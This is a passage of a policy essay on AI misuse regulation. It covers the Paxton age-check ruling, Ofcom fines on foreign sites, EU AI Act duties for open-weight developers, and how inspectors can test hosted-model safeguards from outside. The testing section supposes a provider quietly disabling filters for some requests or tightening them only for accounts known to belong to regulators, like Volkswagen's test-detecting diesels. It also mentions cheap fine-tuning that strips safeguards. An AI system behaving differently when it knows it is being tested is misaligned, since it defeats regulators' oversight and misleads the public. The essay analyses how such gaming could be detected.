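Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. The objection is persuasive for model weights, since a developer that has to approve each user is no longer publishing a model. It is much less persuasive for chips and large cloud servers, because sellers could identify the customers who pay for them.

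### Age checks and the American Constitution

Even a company that a court can easily reach may have a constitutional right to refuse to comply. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), however, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors.

The judges disagreed about how closely the court should examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, a state has to use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim, and few laws survive. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, that doing so requires some way of telling who is a child, and that the burden on adults was incidental. The dissenting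 judges argued that adults have a right to this material, so strict scrutiny should apply to a law that makes them identify themselves to see it.

The *Paxton* ruling strongly supports state age checks on pornography sites, but it offers much less support for checks on general chatbots. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with sex, and a state can't usually require proof of age for lawful conversation about history or homework. The December 2025 decision against Texas's app-store law, which came after *Paxton*, shows that judges still draw this distinction. A law that applied only to a chatbot's sexual role-play would be closer to the one upheld in *Paxton*, but someone would have to decide which conversations it covered.

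### British fines on foreign websites

Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign services that have a significant number of British users or that target the country. Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the American forum 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information. In November it fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million.

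Imposing a fine is much easier than collecting it. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that Britain had no authority over it, and its lawyers said it would not pay. American courts don't generally enforce foreign penalties, so a company with no staff or assets in Britain can ignore Ofcom with few immediate consequences.

Ofcom's stronger option against such a company is to ask a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving its site, or internet providers to block it. These businesses do have offices in Britain. The site may keep running, and people with a VPN may still reach it, but it loses much of its British income and audience. The threat alone seems to influence some services, since several popular pornography sites have blocked British visitors instead of introducing age checks, which satisfies the law but doesn't make the sites safer.

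### European duties on open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on developers, including foreign ones that offer their models in Europe. Since August 2025, the developer of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documents, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties.

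The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model (including with hostile inputs), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer from outside the EU also has to appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

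The threshold may miss some important models. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model for 2.1 million chip-hours. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at full speed in a common training format, so training would have taken at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but this is not automatic.

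The person who strips out a model's safeguards will usually escape these duties too. According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a developer's obligations only if doing so uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Fine-tuning that costs $100 uses far less. The Act therefore mainly regulates the original developer, who is the easiest party to find, and it does so before release becomes irreversible only if the developer tests the model before publishing it. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

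### Checking a safeguard from outside

Inspectors can check a website's age gate by posing as 14-year-olds. They can download an open-weight model and test it privately for months, and the results will hold for every identical copy. A hosted model is harder to check because the company can change its filters at any time and inspectors see only the answers it sends them.

Repeated test requests can still reveal a good deal. If a company switched off a filter for a random share *q* of requests, perhaps to save money, the chance that at least one of *n* test requests would reach the unfiltered model is

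1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the filter were off for 1% of requests, 300 tests would have about a 95% chance of finding the gap. The inspector needs requests that a working filter always blocks, and the company mustn't be able to recognise the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and cut pollution only during it. An AI company could similarly apply stricter filters to accounts it knew belonged to a regulator.

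Outsiders can test other parts of a company's safeguards only with its help. Without it, they can't see how many suspicious accounts its staff reviewed, how often it refused harmless requests, or whether it let a banned customer back in. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the safeguards at the time of the test, and the public has only the company's summary of the findings.

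Regulators could find out more if they had powers like Australia's new ones to read internal records and question staff. A company could also keep a log of which version of each filter handled each request, and lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the log with the regulator every day. If it later altered the log, the fingerprint would no longer match. A match wouldn't prove that the original entries were true. Inspectors could compare the entries with real conversations, but they would then be reading customers' private messages. Using a small random sample with names removed would reduce the intrusion but not eliminate it.

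### Deciding who should be responsible

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes banning open models but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Meta would prefer that app stores and operating systems check ages. A good way to choose between such claims is to ask who could have prevented the misuse with the least burden on everyone else. The answer can differ between a fake nude image and a cyberattack.

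Investigators could collect that evidence by recording, for each serious incident, which companies the wrongdoer relied on, what each company knew at the time, and whether a refusal would have stopped the wrongdoer or only sent them elsewhere. If most fraudsters used hosted models and made suspicious requests for months, the operators should be held responsible. If most used altered open-weight models on rented servers, pressuring chatbot operators would achieve little, and the models' developers and the cloud hosts would be better targets.

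Australia may provide an answer for age checks sooner. About 21% of all the children in the follow-up had kept an account and said a platform had not asked their age. If platforms asked them all and the checks stopped four in five, the share of children with accounts would fall from 42% to about 25%. This estimate is generous because some of these children had other accounts or other ways to keep one. eSafety plans more surveys up to two years after the law began. If they find platforms have started asking and accounts have fallen by about that much, the platforms were the right party to hold responsible. If nearly every child has faced a proper check and most still have accounts, Meta's case for checking age on the device will be much stronger.
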